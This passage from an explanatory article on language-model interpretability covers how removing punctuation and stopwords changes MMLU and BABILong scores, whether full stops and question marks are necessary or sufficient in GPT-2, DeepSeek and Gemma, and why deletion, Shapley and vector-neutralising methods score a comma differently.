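They also deleted such tokens from two tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of other text. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the four models.

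| Removed | Llama 3 8B, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, BABILong | Mistral 7B, MMLU | Mistral 7B, BABILong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 43.0 | 38.8 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 36.8 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 32.2 |
| Stopwords | 36.5 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 32.4 |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 35.1 | 30.7 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3 | 36.0 | 39.2 | 31.2 |

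Removing punctuation lowered scores by about one point on MMLU and three to five on the long texts, which fits the idea that models use it to keep track of distant information. Razzhigaev and colleagues favour this explanation, but others are possible. Stopwords include "not", and a text without them is unlike anything the models saw in training. Having GPT-4o choose what to remove was meant to preserve the meaning, but on BABILong, Mistral did slightly worse with GPT-4o's choices than when every stopword and punctuation mark was removed. The loss of places to store information can't easily explain that result on its own.

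Models also differ in how much they depend on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer logic questions, then set selected vectors to zero to test whether full stops and question marks were necessary (accuracy collapsed without them) and sufficient (accuracy held up with only them). Both were true in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers the question mark alone was enough, probably because it ends the prompt, where the model produces its answer, which makes the GPT-2 result less striking. The full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient in any of them. The task was reasoning, so a sentiment classifier based on Gemma might behave differently.

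### Input words and internal positions

Changing a comma's vector inside the model alters the sentiment summary that later layers use. Deleting the comma from the review is a different test, because the model may then store its summary at the next word instead.

Suppose a review says "The plot was dull, and I left early". "Dull" adds 0.5 to the negative score directly and another 0.5 through a copy at the comma, and the model has no other place to keep the copy. Three reasonable ways of scoring the two tokens then disagree:

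| Method | "dull" | comma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the token from the text | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the token in the text | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Neutralise the token's vector in a middle layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two methods attribute the score to input words, and the third attributes it to internal positions. If the model could store the copy at "and" just as well, the comma's scores under the first two methods would drop to zero, while its score in the middle layer would stay at 0.5. None of these scores means that commas are negative, because in a review that calls the plot "superb", the same comma would store positive sentiment. A ranking based on internal positions could therefore put the comma near the top for both classes.

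A high score at a comma may therefore mean that the model stores information there. It may also come from a shortcut in the data, like the full stops in ChatGPT's texts, or from the attribution method, as in the experiments by Kamp and colleagues. Swapping "dull" for "superb" but keeping the comma would help to distinguish these explanations. If the comma's score changes sign, it depends on the words before it. The next step is to trace the comma's vector back to those words, as Le Bail and colleagues traced a World feature to "(AFP)".
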